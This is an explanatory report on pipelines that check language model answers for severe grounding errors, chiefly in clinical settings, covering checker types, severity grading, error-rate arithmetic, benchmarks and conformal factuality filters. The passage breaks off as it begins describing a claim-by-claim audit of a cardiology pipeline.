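# Review pipelines for preventing serious factual errors in language model outputs, and testing for drift

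## Severe grounding errors and the parts of a review pipeline

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. People use such models to answer questions, summarise records and draft reports. The answers read fluently whether or not they are right. Some contain statements that no source supports, which researchers usually call hallucinations, and a doctor or engineer who acts on one can do serious harm. A review pipeline runs a series of checks on an answer before it reaches the reader, then releases the answer, revises it, withholds it or refers it to a person.

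An important question about a review pipeline is how many serious errors still get through. This is hard to answer, largely because studies of language models commonly count errors but seldom assess how serious they are. Bednarczyk and colleagues, whose review appears in the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, looked at 30 studies of medical summarisation and found only one that analysed the risk to patients.

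### The path of an answer

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant for the minimum rate that counts as an "atrial high-rate episode", a spell of fast beating in the heart's upper chambers, under a European cardiology guideline. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, produces half a dozen sentences, one of which gives the threshold as 175 beats per minute. The guideline's figure is 170. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports this real error from an audit of a similar pipeline.

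The pipeline first splits the answer into claims, single statements that can be checked separately, because one sentence can contain both a wrong threshold and correct advice about what to do next. Masimov and colleagues also label each claim as a fact about the guideline or a fact about the patient, since a claim that a particular patient is 71 years old can't be checked against a guideline.

For each claim about the guideline, a search then retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the claim. If the search misses the passage that contains the figure 170, no later step can compare that figure with 175. The checker, which may be another language model, an ordinary program or a person, compares the claim with the retrieved passages and labels it supported, refuted or unverifiable. In the cardiology pipeline, a refuted claim goes back to the generator for rewriting, and the new answer goes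 through splitting, retrieval and checking again, for up to three rounds.

The pipeline in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) can withhold an answer that fails its checks as well as revise it. A small model first writes an answer without retrieval, and the pipeline splits the answer into claims and scores its confidence in them. If the score reaches a threshold (their example is 70), the user receives the answer immediately. Otherwise the pipeline searches trusted archives for the subject, discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer from the rest and scores the new claims against those documents. If they score poorly, it searches the open web. If that also fails, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

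The design has two gaps. First, answers that take the early exit are not checked against any outside source, and on one set of general-knowledge questions a fifth of the queries skipped retrieval this way. Second, no stage examines the question itself. When Haque and colleagues asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, the pipeline found accurate documents about his 2022 win and confirmed a second win that had never happened.

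The remaining outcome is referral to a person. In *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system that drafts diabetes risk reports, a panel opens beside the report whenever a check fails and shows what the report states next to what the patient's data support. The physician then accepts or overrides. The developers demonstrated this by altering a report to say that fasting blood glucose was rising when the data showed it was stable. The physician can judge a specific discrepancy without rereading the whole report to find one, but gets no such help with errors the checks miss.

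### What counts as a grounding error

A grounding error is a claim that the designated source material contradicts or does not support, whether or not the claim is true. If a patient's record wrongly lists no allergies, a summary that repeats the entry is false and dangerous but contains no grounding error. Checking the summary against the record cannot expose the mistake.

Reviewers should distinguish contradiction from lack of support, because a checker has different evidence for each. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, call an error an inaccuracy if the correct value was in the doctor's original note, and a hallucination if it was not. Other researchers use the terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination for much the same distinction. A checker can point to the passage that proves a contradiction,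 but it can only infer a lack of support from a failed search, which may have missed a relevant passage.

A statement can also be true and unsupported. Raters in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* repeatedly found inferences that the calls did not support. In one summary, the model inferred from vital signs that a patient was haemodynamically stable (had adequate blood pressure and circulation), although nobody on the call had said so. In another, it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that follows liver failure, when the callers had mentioned only an altered mental state and a history of cirrhosis. The raters labelled such inferences as hallucinations but did not report them as inaccurate. Under the definition here, they are grounding errors. Even a correct inference counts as an error because the summary is a record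 of the call, and if it includes a diagnosis nobody made, the next reader cannot tell which diagnoses came from a doctor.

Omissions are a different kind of failure because there is no claim to check. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) counts an omission as a factual error if a competent expert would have thought the missing fact necessary. The clinical studies count omissions separately. In one consultation from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025), a doctor told a patient to call straight back if a pregnancy test was positive. The model's note left out this instruction, and the reviewing clinicians graded the omission as major. A pipeline that only checks the claims in the note would find them all supported and miss the omission.

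This blind spot matters a great deal on some tasks. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools on requests for specialist advice, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. That share may be somewhat high, because the automatic grader often scored an action as omitted when the model had implied it without stating it. Omissions are also more likely in open-ended advice than in answers to narrow factual questions. Even so, a pipeline could remove every grounding error from such advice and still leave most of the severe errors in place.

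Outdated claims have a different cause. A model may have learned the previous edition of a guideline and repeat it faithfully. If the designated source is the new edition and the two disagree, the claim is a grounding error, but the model didn't invent it. Masimov and colleagues therefore put "version mismatch" in its own class, and use another class for claims that are correct according to an outside source but absent from the guideline. By contrast, the taxonomy in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* puts false and outdated medical facts in a single category. A separate class is more useful to anyone running a pipeline because outdated claims need a different remedy. It also draws attention to the reverse case, in which the pipeline's own library is out of date. The checker will then pass old claims and refute current ones, and its verdicts will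 look normal.

### Severity as the consequence of acting on a claim

A grounding error is severe if it could cause serious harm or a wrong decision when the reader acts on it. Severity depends on what the claim is used for rather than how far its wording departs from the source. Four cases illustrate the definition.

Suppose a guideline says to stop a drug once a measure of kidney function falls below 30, but a model's answer says 25. A patient who measures 27 would keep taking a drug they should have stopped. The error is severe, even though it changes only one number and makes no difference to most patients. An error of the same size would not be severe in a figure that doesn't affect treatment.

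An invented citation for a true statement is harder to classify. The medical advice is correct and only its stated source is wrong, so a doctor who follows the advice does the right thing. On a strict reading the error is therefore not severe, unless somebody's decision depends on the citation itself, as it would for a lawyer filing a document or a committee that adopts a rule because an official guideline contains it. Masimov and colleagues, however, call fabricated attribution the most clinically dangerous category. Their concern makes most sense when the citation lends authority to content that is also wrong, but such content already qualifies as severe.

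In the third case, "may be considered" becomes "is recommended". Cardiology guidelines use these phrases as grades. "May be considered" leaves a treatment to the doctor's judgement because the evidence for it is thin, while "is recommended" means the doctor should give it. A reader who trusts the altered version may stop weighing the risks, so the error is severe whenever the treatment carries risks worth weighing. The change is easy to miss because almost every word of the sentence is still correct. Similar errors occurred in the summaries of the hospital calls. When the referring physician had only considered a drug or had it ready, the summary sometimes listed it as given, and the receiving team could reasonably decide not to give it.

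The last case is a wrong date that no reader relies on, such as the year of a guideline's first edition in an answer about current treatment. It is a grounding error because the source contradicts it, but it is not severe. Whether an error about timing is severe depends on whether readers rely on it. The 31 call summaries concerned transfers of patients with heart attacks, where the time of an event can decide the treatment, and two of them put events in the wrong order.

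Each of these verdicts requires more than comparing two pieces of text. A checker that reports only "supported" or "refuted" gives all four cases the same label. Someone who knows how the answer will be used has to grade the severity, or at least write the rules a program uses to grade it.

### How experts grade severity, and how far they agree

Asgari and colleagues carried out one of the larger exercises of this kind. They used GPT-4 to produce 450 clinical notes in 18 experiments, each with 25 primary care consultations, varying the prompt and the workflow. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, two to each note, and compared every sentence with the consultation transcript. They marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise.

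Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Eighty-four of those hallucinations (44%) were major, or about one per 155 sentences. The reviewers also checked 49,590 transcript sentences and found 1,712 omissions (3.45%), of which 286 (16.7%) were major. Hallucinations were much more likely to be major than omissions were, a difference emphasized in the paper, but major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The most common hallucinations were fabrications (82 cases), followed by negations (56), in which the note negated something established in the consultation. For example, one note read "No other significant symptoms" after the patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot.

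Asgari and colleagues published examples with their preprint that show how the severity rule applies to true but unsupported statements. A note gave an assessment of chronic cough and breathlessness that the doctor never stated. The reviewer called it "not explicitly mentioned but accurate" and graded it minor. An urgent referral to the emergency department, also absent from the transcript, counted as major.

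The results warrant some caution because all the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose note-writing product supplied the baseline prompts, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The pooled figures also average over configurations with very different results. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. A clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements between the two reviewers, but the article gives no figure for how often they disagreed.

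In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025), 12 physicians graded 840 model outputs on four levels of risk, each tied to an action: no expert review, optional review, required review, or a complete rewrite. On the 90 outputs that several physicians graded, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.848, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.560 for one-line summaries of patients' questions to 0.943 for translations of hospital records into Spanish. It was 0.754 when the grades were reduced to safe and unsafe, the division a pipeline acts on.

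Reviewers agree more easily on whether an error exists than on how bad it is. In the study by Williams and colleagues, two reviewers read each emergency department summary and agreed in 92% to 96% of their initial judgements about whether an error was present. A single physician then scored the potential harm of the errors in the GPT-4 summaries, so the study has no measure of agreement on harm. The mean score was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level for potentially permanent harm. The worst was a summary that gave a migraine patient a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke". These errors look mild compared with the hallucinations in Asgari's study, where reviewers called 44% major. However, the two studies used different documents and different definitions of severity, and an error can change a patient's management without threatening permanent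 injury. A percentage of severe errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study defined severity.

The rule for settling disagreements between raters also matters. The physicians who rated actions for Wu and colleagues gave scores within three adjacent points of each other, on a nine-point scale, for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. The researchers still considered ratings of severe harm inherently noisy, so they counted an action as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so, and otherwise moved it down a tier. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a study that did the reverse and always kept the more severe of two conflicting labels. Both rules are defensible, because requiring unanimity keeps one anxious rater from inflating the count, while keeping the more severe label stops one lenient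 rater from hiding a danger. For a pipeline meant to prevent severe errors, keeping the more severe label is probably the better default, though it leads to more referrals.

### From catch rate to the error rate among accepted answers

Three rates describe how a checker handles a stream of answers. The catch rate is the share of severely wrong answers that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags. Coverage is the share of all answers that the pipeline accepts. Readers care about a fourth rate, the share of accepted answers that are still severely wrong.

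That number follows from simple counting. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are severely wrong, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, and suppose that the pipeline withholds whatever the checker flags. The bad answers that slip through make up p(1 − c) of the total. The good answers that survive make up (1 − p)(1 − f). Together they give the coverage, and so:

error rate among accepted answers = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

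If 50 of 1,000 answers are severely wrong, a checker that flags 90% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones stops 45 of the 50 bad answers and 95 of the 950 good ones. The pipeline releases the other 860 answers, 5 of which are bad, so the error rate among accepted answers is 0.58%. Of the 140 rejected answers, 95, or about two in three, had nothing seriously wrong.

If the same checker reviews answers from a weaker generator, with 200 bad answers in 1,000, it still stops 90% of them, but 20 get through, alongside 720 good ones. The error rate among accepted answers rises to 2.7%, between four and five times as high, even though the checker hasn't changed. This happens because the checker multiplies the ratio of bad to good answers by a fixed factor, (1 − c)/(1 − f), which is one ninth here. Developers can therefore promise a proportional improvement on the generator, but to promise a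 fixed level of safety they must know how often the generator goes wrong.

The checker's catch rate affects the error rate far more than its false alarm rate does. In the first example, eliminating false alarms would lower the error rate only from 0.58% to 0.52%, while raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would lower it to 0.06%. False alarms mostly reduce coverage. Figures from Aali and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff between error rate and coverage. They measured how well language models separate safe from unsafe medical text, before and after training them for the task. The last two columns below apply the formula to a generator that gets 5% of its answers wrong.

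| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 83.5% | 13.9% | 83% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o, trained | 79.2% | 9.4% | 87% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 8.6% | 4.0% | 96% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 91.9% | 44.0% | 54% | 0.8% |

The small trained model releases the cleanest answers but withholds almost half of all answers. These are older models, and the researchers instructed the generator to plant errors in many of the test outputs, so the catch rates may not carry over to errors that a model makes unprompted. "Unsafe" includes both moderate and high risk.

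Low coverage can also cause harm, because withholding an answer is safe only if the reader has another source to consult. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any model they tested.

The catch rate used in the formula also has to be the rate for severe errors. If a checker flags all of 80 trivial errors but only half of 20 severe ones, its overall catch rate is 90%, but its catch rate for severe errors is 50%. Rates per claim also differ from rates per answer. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of correct claims, and one flag is enough to stop an answer, then about 10% of error-free answers with ten claims each will fail, assuming false alarms are independent.

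Revision also changes these rates, because the pipeline can release answers it had flagged. Suppose it rewrites the 140 rejected answers from the first example and releases them all, but one in ten still contains a severe error. Coverage rises to 100%, but the number of released answers with severe errors rises from 5 to 19, and the error rate from 0.58% to 1.9%.

The generator's share of errors, p, can also change with the prompt and workflow. Asgari and colleagues used one model throughout, but three of their experiments, each with 25 notes, produced 1, 4 and 25 major hallucinations. If a team measures its pipeline under one prompt and then adopts another, many times more errors may reach the checker. The new errors may also be of a different kind, in which case the catch rate measured under the old prompt no longer applies.

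## How a checker judges a claim and when an answer is accepted

A checker's catch rate and false alarm rate depend on what it compares and how. Pipelines use four main methods: a small classifier trained for the comparison, a general language model that reads retrieved passages, a model that searches for its own evidence, and an ordinary program that matches numbers, quotations and citations. The methods differ in how they handle the cardiology claim that the minimum rate for an atrial high-rate episode is 175 beats per minute, when the guideline's minimum is 170.

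### Trained entailment classifiers

A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. An entailment classifier is a small language model trained on many labelled pairs of texts to recognise this relation. It takes a passage and a claim and returns a probability for each of three labels: entailment, contradiction, or neutral, which means that the passage neither entails nor contradicts the claim. It is fast and uses little compute because it doesn't generate text.

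HaluGate, which the open-source project vLLM released in December 2025, works in three steps. One classifier checks whether the user's question calls for facts, and requests for poems or code skip the remaining steps. A second takes the source text, the question and the answer together, scores each word of the answer for lack of support, and joins neighbouring words that score above 0.8 into phrases. An entailment classifier then compares each phrase with the source. In vLLM's example, an answer dates the Eiffel Tower to 1950 and gives its height as 500 metres, while the source text gives 1887–1889 and 330 metres. The system labels both figures as contradictions. It should treat "175" in the cardiology claim the same way. The operator can set the system to attach a warning, block the answer or only log the result.

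According to vLLM, the word-level detector on its own misses nearly half of all hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false alarms. The entailment step can remove false alarms, but it examines only the phrases the detector flagged, so it can't catch what the detector missed.

HaluGate also assigns a severity score of 4 to a claim that contradicts the source and 2 to a claim the source neither supports nor contradicts. The score doesn't account for the consequences of an error, so an invented drug dose that isn't in the source would score 2, while a construction date that contradicts the source would score 4.

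An entailment classifier uses only the two texts it is given. If there is no source text to compare with the claim, HaluGate marks the answer as unverified. The result also depends on how the claim is worded. Suppose the splitting step turns the cardiology sentence into "A rate of 175 beats per minute counts as an atrial high-rate episode". The guideline entails that sentence because 175 is above 170, so the classifier would correctly label it as supported, and the error in the original answer would go undetected.

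### Language models that read the passages

A general-purpose language model can make the same comparison if it is given the claim, the retrieved passages and written instructions that define what counts as support. It returns a label, often with a score and a reason. For the cardiology claim, it should return "refuted" and cite the figure 170.

Large models used this way have known biases. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) lists sensitivity to the order of the material and a preference for longer answers and for text the model wrote itself. One remedy is to restrict the model's answer to a single word from a fixed list. The "decision models" that several companies released in 2026 go further and return a probability for each permitted answer without generating any text.

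*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a less direct comparison. A smaller model answers the question afresh from only the passages the generator cited, and the pipeline accepts the original answer if the two answers share enough pairs of consecutive words. This is a poor test for wrong numbers. Two fifteen-word sentences that differ only in "170" and "175" share 12 of their 14 word pairs, or 86%, which is well above the recommended thresholds of 20% to 50%.

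A model that reads passages cannot use evidence that the search failed to retrieve. Without the passage containing 170, it may return "unverifiable", or it may rely on what it learned in training and accept 175.

Such models also have trouble with the links between statements. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) planted six kinds of error in long summaries and asked models to name the kind. GPT-5 correctly named 62% of errors about circumstances such as time or place. For errors that reversed the order of two events, or cause and effect, GPT-5 named 17% and OpenAI's o3 named none. A model can notice an error and misname it, so these percentages are not catch rates. But GPT-5 was not lenient overall, since it cleared only 41% of the summaries that contained no planted error.

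### Checkers that search for evidence

A search-based checker receives a claim, queries a search engine or database, reads the results, and returns a verdict with the sources it found. For the cardiology claim, it would probably find the guideline and the figure 170, but it might instead find an older document that uses 175 and mark the claim as supported. It cannot detect that a claim departs from the designated source when another source agrees with the claim.

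Searching also produces false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on genuine bibliography entries and on fake or altered ones. GPT-5.1 working from memory flagged 84% of the fake or altered entries and 41% of the genuine ones. With up to five database lookups per entry, it flagged 97% of the fake or altered entries and 48% of the genuine ones. The model tended to flag an entry as soon as one lookup returned no match.

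A pipeline can avoid some of this by keeping the passages that the generator used. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) store the source passage with each output in their system for preparing training data. They argue that a checker that has to find the evidence again may retrieve a passage that is only approximately relevant, and so introduce errors where grounding matters most.

### Programs that compare numbers, quotations and citations

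An ordinary program treats the claim and the source as strings of characters. It extracts numbers, quoted words or parts of a reference from the claim, searches the whole source for them, and returns a match or a mismatch. It would find "175" in the cardiology claim, fail to find it in the passage, and flag the claim. It gives the same result every time it runs on the same text.

A program that only compares numbers cannot interpret meaning. If the passage also mentions a 175 mg dose, a program that looks for the number anywhere in the text will pass the claim. It will also flag a true claim that writes 40% as "two in five". *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that applies a number-comparison rule after language models have judged each claim. On a benchmark of 29,320 claims, the rule decided 136 verdicts, catching 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejecting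 107 supported ones. Supported claims were about three and a half times as common in the benchmark, so the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims wrongly rejected were nearly equal, each just under half a percent.

Programs do better on citations. The simplest check in Kim and colleagues' study looked up each entry's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication. It flagged 22% of the bad entries and 4% of the good ones. It missed some bad entries because a false reference can carry a real DOI. A fuller program, which compared titles, authors and venues across databases, flagged 82% of the bad entries and 5% of the good ones. When it passed only the entries it couldn't resolve to GPT-5.1, the two together flagged 97% of the bad entries and 4% of the good ones. Kim and colleagues developed this program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an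 upper bound. None of these checks reads the cited work, so a citation to a real paper passes even if the paper doesn't contain what it is cited for.

### Accuracy on public benchmarks

The current benchmarks grew out of a few earlier systems. FActScore (2023) split biographies into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia, while SAFE (2024) checked such facts with web searches. MiniCheck (2024) was a small trained model that matched GPT-4 at comparing claims with documents. Its developers also assembled LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for this task. The benchmark's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the task as assessing "whether statements are supported by evidence documents". The claims come from 11 datasets and were labelled by people. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate for unsupported claims and the share of supported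 claims that the checker accepts, so random guessing scores about 50.

In November 2026 the best published score was 79.5, and Hobbs and Hinson, who sell GauntletScore, measured the same score for their product. *ThinknCheck* (2026) gives 77.4 for the larger version of MiniCheck and 75.9 for GPT-4o, both from 2024. The best score has risen by only about two points in two years, while language models have improved greatly at most other tasks. The labels may be part of the reason. All the leading checkers score about 60 on ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, and ambiguous claims or disputed labels are a likely cause of such similar scores.

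Models with similar scores can also make different errors. Hobbs and Hinson tested three unnamed commercial models separately on a sample of 2,992 claims. The last two columns below come from applying the formula for accepted answers to single claims, assuming 5% of claims are unsupported at the start.

| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Claims accepted | Unsupported among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
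| Decision model A | 67.8% | 10.5% | 87% | 1.9% |
| Decision model B | 66.6% | 11.0% | 86% | 1.9% |
| General-purpose model C | 79.5% | 20.3% | 77% | 1.3% |

Models A and C have balanced accuracies within a point of each other, but A misses about a third of unsupported claims, while C misses about a fifth. C would be the better choice for a pipeline meant to stop severe errors, if its users can tolerate twice as many false alarms.

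Averages over 11 datasets also hide how much the catch rate depends on the material. On the full benchmark, model A caught 84% of the unsupported claims in a question-answering dataset, but only 21 of 57 in a dataset of long news articles with multi-sentence summaries. Most of those summaries were right apart from a single detail. The complete GauntletScore system caught 33 of the 57, and about half of the additional catches came from reading the summary one sentence at a time, which supports splitting answers into claims. A change of subject can matter even more, as in *ThinknCheck*'s results, where MiniCheck scored exactly 50 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, which is no better than guessing.

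Papers are hard to compare because they use different measures. Bai and colleagues report macro-F1, another way of averaging performance on supported and unsupported claims, for six of the same datasets. GPT-5 averaged 85.9 and MiniCheck 81.4. They report 76 for GPT-5 on ExpertQA, well above the score of about 60 that leading checkers reach on the public leaderboard.

All these scores have two further weaknesses as evidence about severe errors. The labels are public, so some checkers may have been trained on them. The labels also record only whether the document supports a claim, so the scores don't show what share of severe errors a checker catches.

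Other leaderboards test generators, which helps to estimate how many errors reach the checker. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that no model averaged as high as 70% across the four tests in its FACTS suite, but only one of those tests concerns answers based on supplied documents. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on the software company Vectara's leaderboard of document summaries. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. These rates also come from a checker, a trained classifier that Vectara has used to score the summaries since 2023, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* by Tamber, Bao and colleagues.

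### From a score to a decision

Most checkers return a score, and the pipeline accepts a claim if the score reaches a threshold. An example from *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks descriptions of images, uses a threshold of 0.940. In one description, four true claims scored between 0.947 and 0.972 and two false ones scored below 0.940, so the threshold separated them. In another, the true claim "There is a wine glass on the table" scored 0.927, and the system deleted it. A lower threshold would have kept this claim but also accepted any false claim with a similar score.

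Hobbs and Hinson's results show the size of this tradeoff on real data. The table compares three rules for accepting the benchmark's 29,320 claims. The middle row is an estimate from the published rates for each dataset.

| Rule | Claims accepted | Unsupported among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 22% |
| Accept what the full system confirms | about 68% | about 5.6% |
| Accept only what two models both support with high confidence | 20% | 1.3% |

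The strictest rule removes most of the errors, but it also discards about three quarters of the supported claims.

A pipeline also has to turn verdicts on claims into a decision about the answer. It can withhold the whole answer if one claim fails, or delete the failed claim and release the rest. Deletion gives the reader more, but the remaining text may not make sense without the deleted claim. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes methods that map which claims depend on which, so that when the filter removes a premise, it also removes the conclusions that rest on it. These methods require a reliable map, which may not exist in practice.

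### How a calibration set fixes the threshold

A score of 0.94 does not mean a 94% chance that the claim is true, so someone has to measure how scores relate to errors. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) showed how to do this with a statistical guarantee. The method, called conformal factuality, deletes claims that score below a threshold chosen to provide that guarantee.

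The developers first collect a calibration set, a sample of questions like those the system will face. The generator answers each question, a program splits the answers into claims, and the checker scores every claim. People then check each claim against a reference and label it true or false. The system can compute a score for any new claim, but it has labels only for claims in the calibration set.

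Next, the developers find the safe threshold for each answer, which is the lowest one that would leave no false claim in it. Suppose an answer has three true claims, which score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and one false claim, which scores 0.80. The safe threshold lies just above 0.80. It removes the false claim and, unavoidably, the true one at 0.60.

Finally, they sort the safe thresholds from lowest to highest. With n calibration questions and a permitted failure rate α, the threshold for future use is the one at this position, rounded up to a whole number:

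position = (n + 1)(1 − α)

For 50 questions and a failure rate of 10%, this gives 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the developers take the 46th threshold in the ranking. The method guarantees that, for a new question, every remaining claim is true with probability at least 1 − α. The proof's only assumption about the data is exchangeability, meaning that the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, so that nothing distinguishes it from them in advance. The new question's safe threshold is then equally likely to fall at any of the 51 positions in the ranking. It has a 46/51 chance, or 90.2%, of falling among the first 46, and in those cases the chosen threshold is high enough.

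The method's guarantee comes from the calibration set and does not depend on how good the checker is. A poor checker gives high scores to false claims, which raises the safe thresholds and makes the filter delete more. The checker's accuracy on the benchmarks therefore affects how much text the filter keeps.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They scored a claim mainly by how often it recurred in five other answers to the same question. For biographies, deleting about half the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from under a third to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

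The formula also sets a minimum failure rate α of 1/(n + 1), so a calibration set of 50 questions can't guarantee a rate below about 2%. Guaranteeing a rate of one failure in 1,000 takes at least 999 questions, with every claim in every answer labelled. With only 999, the threshold would be the highest safe threshold in the set, so a single answer would determine it. This limit is a serious obstacle for severe errors, where one failure in 50 may be far too many.

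In principle, the guarantee can apply to severe errors alone. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extended it to any measure of harm that is zero for an empty answer and never rises when the filter deletes a claim. Whether an answer contains a severe grounding error is one such measure. Developers could label severity in the calibration set and so delete fewer harmless claims, but the set would need just as many questions.

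### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee holds on average across all questions and all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A team that calibrates once could therefore miss its target by a wide margin. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation.

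An average over all questions also may not hold for each topic. If nine tenths of the questions are on common subjects and 92% of those answers are free of errors, the system meets a 90% target even if only 72% of answers on rare subjects are error-free. Cherian and colleagues observed this kind of disparity in biographies of people on Wikipedia. They permitted up to three false claims per biography and grouped the subjects by page views. The original method's failure rate varied with page views. A version with separate guarantees for each group met its target in every group by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. But the groups have to be chosen in advance, so a hospital that calibrates by medical specialty has no guarantee for, say, pregnant patients within a specialty.

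The guarantee also counts answers that the filter has emptied, because an answer with no claims contains no false ones. Suppose a system meets a 90% target on 100 questions and returns nothing for 60 of them. All ten failures are then among the 40 answers that readers actually receive, so a quarter of the accepted answers contain a false claim. In general:

error rate among non-empty answers = failure rate over all questions / share of answers that are not empty

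Finally, the guarantee no longer holds when new questions or answers differ from the calibration set. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated the filter on Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 answers and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share fell sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but the filter then left many more answers empty. Changing the generator or prompt is therefore a reason to recalibrate, even if the questions stay the same.

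Some later methods have a similar name but offer a different guarantee. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes one that returns a set of candidate answers and guarantees, with a stated probability, that at least one is correct. This is useful if a later step can pick out the correct answer, but it doesn't protect a reader who takes the first answer in the set from a severe error.

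### Looking safe by saying little

One objection to these methods is that they reward withholding answers. A system that withholds every answer has no errors among its accepted answers and satisfies any conformal guarantee. Real systems can come close to this. When Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, the original conformal method had to delete almost the entire answer to reach a 90% guarantee. Across their medical questions, it kept an average of 24% of the claims at that level.

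The objection is correct about error rates reported alone, but reporting coverage beside them solves the problem. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim and the share of those answers that contain no false claims. The second figure is 100% minus the error rate that readers experience. A developer who publishes both can't raise the second by emptying answers without visibly lowering the first.

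Better scoring can also improve the tradeoff. Cherian and colleagues raised the share of medical claims kept at the 90% level from 24% to 39% by learning how to combine four existing scores. Chen and colleagues found that a small entailment classifier ranked claims in biographies as well as or better than much larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the generator towards high-scoring answers instead of deleting claims afterwards. This preserves more useful content, especially where claims depend on one another.

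Cherian and colleagues also tried relaxing the guarantee for each question until about 70% of the claims remained, and telling the user the resulting probability that the answer contained no false claim. The shingles answer stayed almost intact, with a probability of 63%. Reporting that figure is more honest than giving an unqualified answer, but in medicine it is a reason to refer the question to a person rather than release the answer.

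If the filter leaves only the advice to consult a healthcare provider, the answer counts as non-empty and true but can still be useless. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. Deleting claims can also create a severe omission, for example by removing a true warning about when to stop a drug.

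## What a checker lets through: a cardiology pipeline audited claim by claim

Few researchers have measured what a checker misses, because doing so requires someone to read the claims it accepted. Most evaluations of review pipelines count every flagged claim as an error and every accepted claim as correct. Masimov and colleagues, whose audit found the 175-beat threshold, tested both assumptions. They examined every claim their checker refuted on its first pass, and a physician reviewed a sample of the claims it accepted.

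### The experiment

The researchers prepared 160 questions on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). Eighty concern the 2025 guideline on heart valve disease. The others concern guidelines from 2021 to 2024 on atrial fibrillation (50 questions), diseases of the heart muscle (20) and the prevention of heart disease (10). Recent guidelines are a hard test because a model may have learned an older edition. A hundred questions describe a patient from a published case report and ask how the guideline applies, and the other 60 ask for facts such as thresholds. Qwen3-Max, which comes from a different developer than the pipeline's models, drafted the questions. One of the paper's authors, a practising internist, reviewed them all and corrected 40.

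In this pipeline, GPT-5.4 is told to be specific and not to hedge. It writes six or seven sentences from memory and later rewrites whatever the checker refutes. The checker, GPT-4.1-mini, is a smaller and much cheaper model that splits the answer into claims and compares each one with five retrieved guideline passages. GPT-5.4 never sees the guideline, so its answers probably contain more errors than those of a system that reads the source before writing. The pipeline also lets "unverifiable" claims through, so it doesn't try to remove statements that the guideline neither supports nor refutes.

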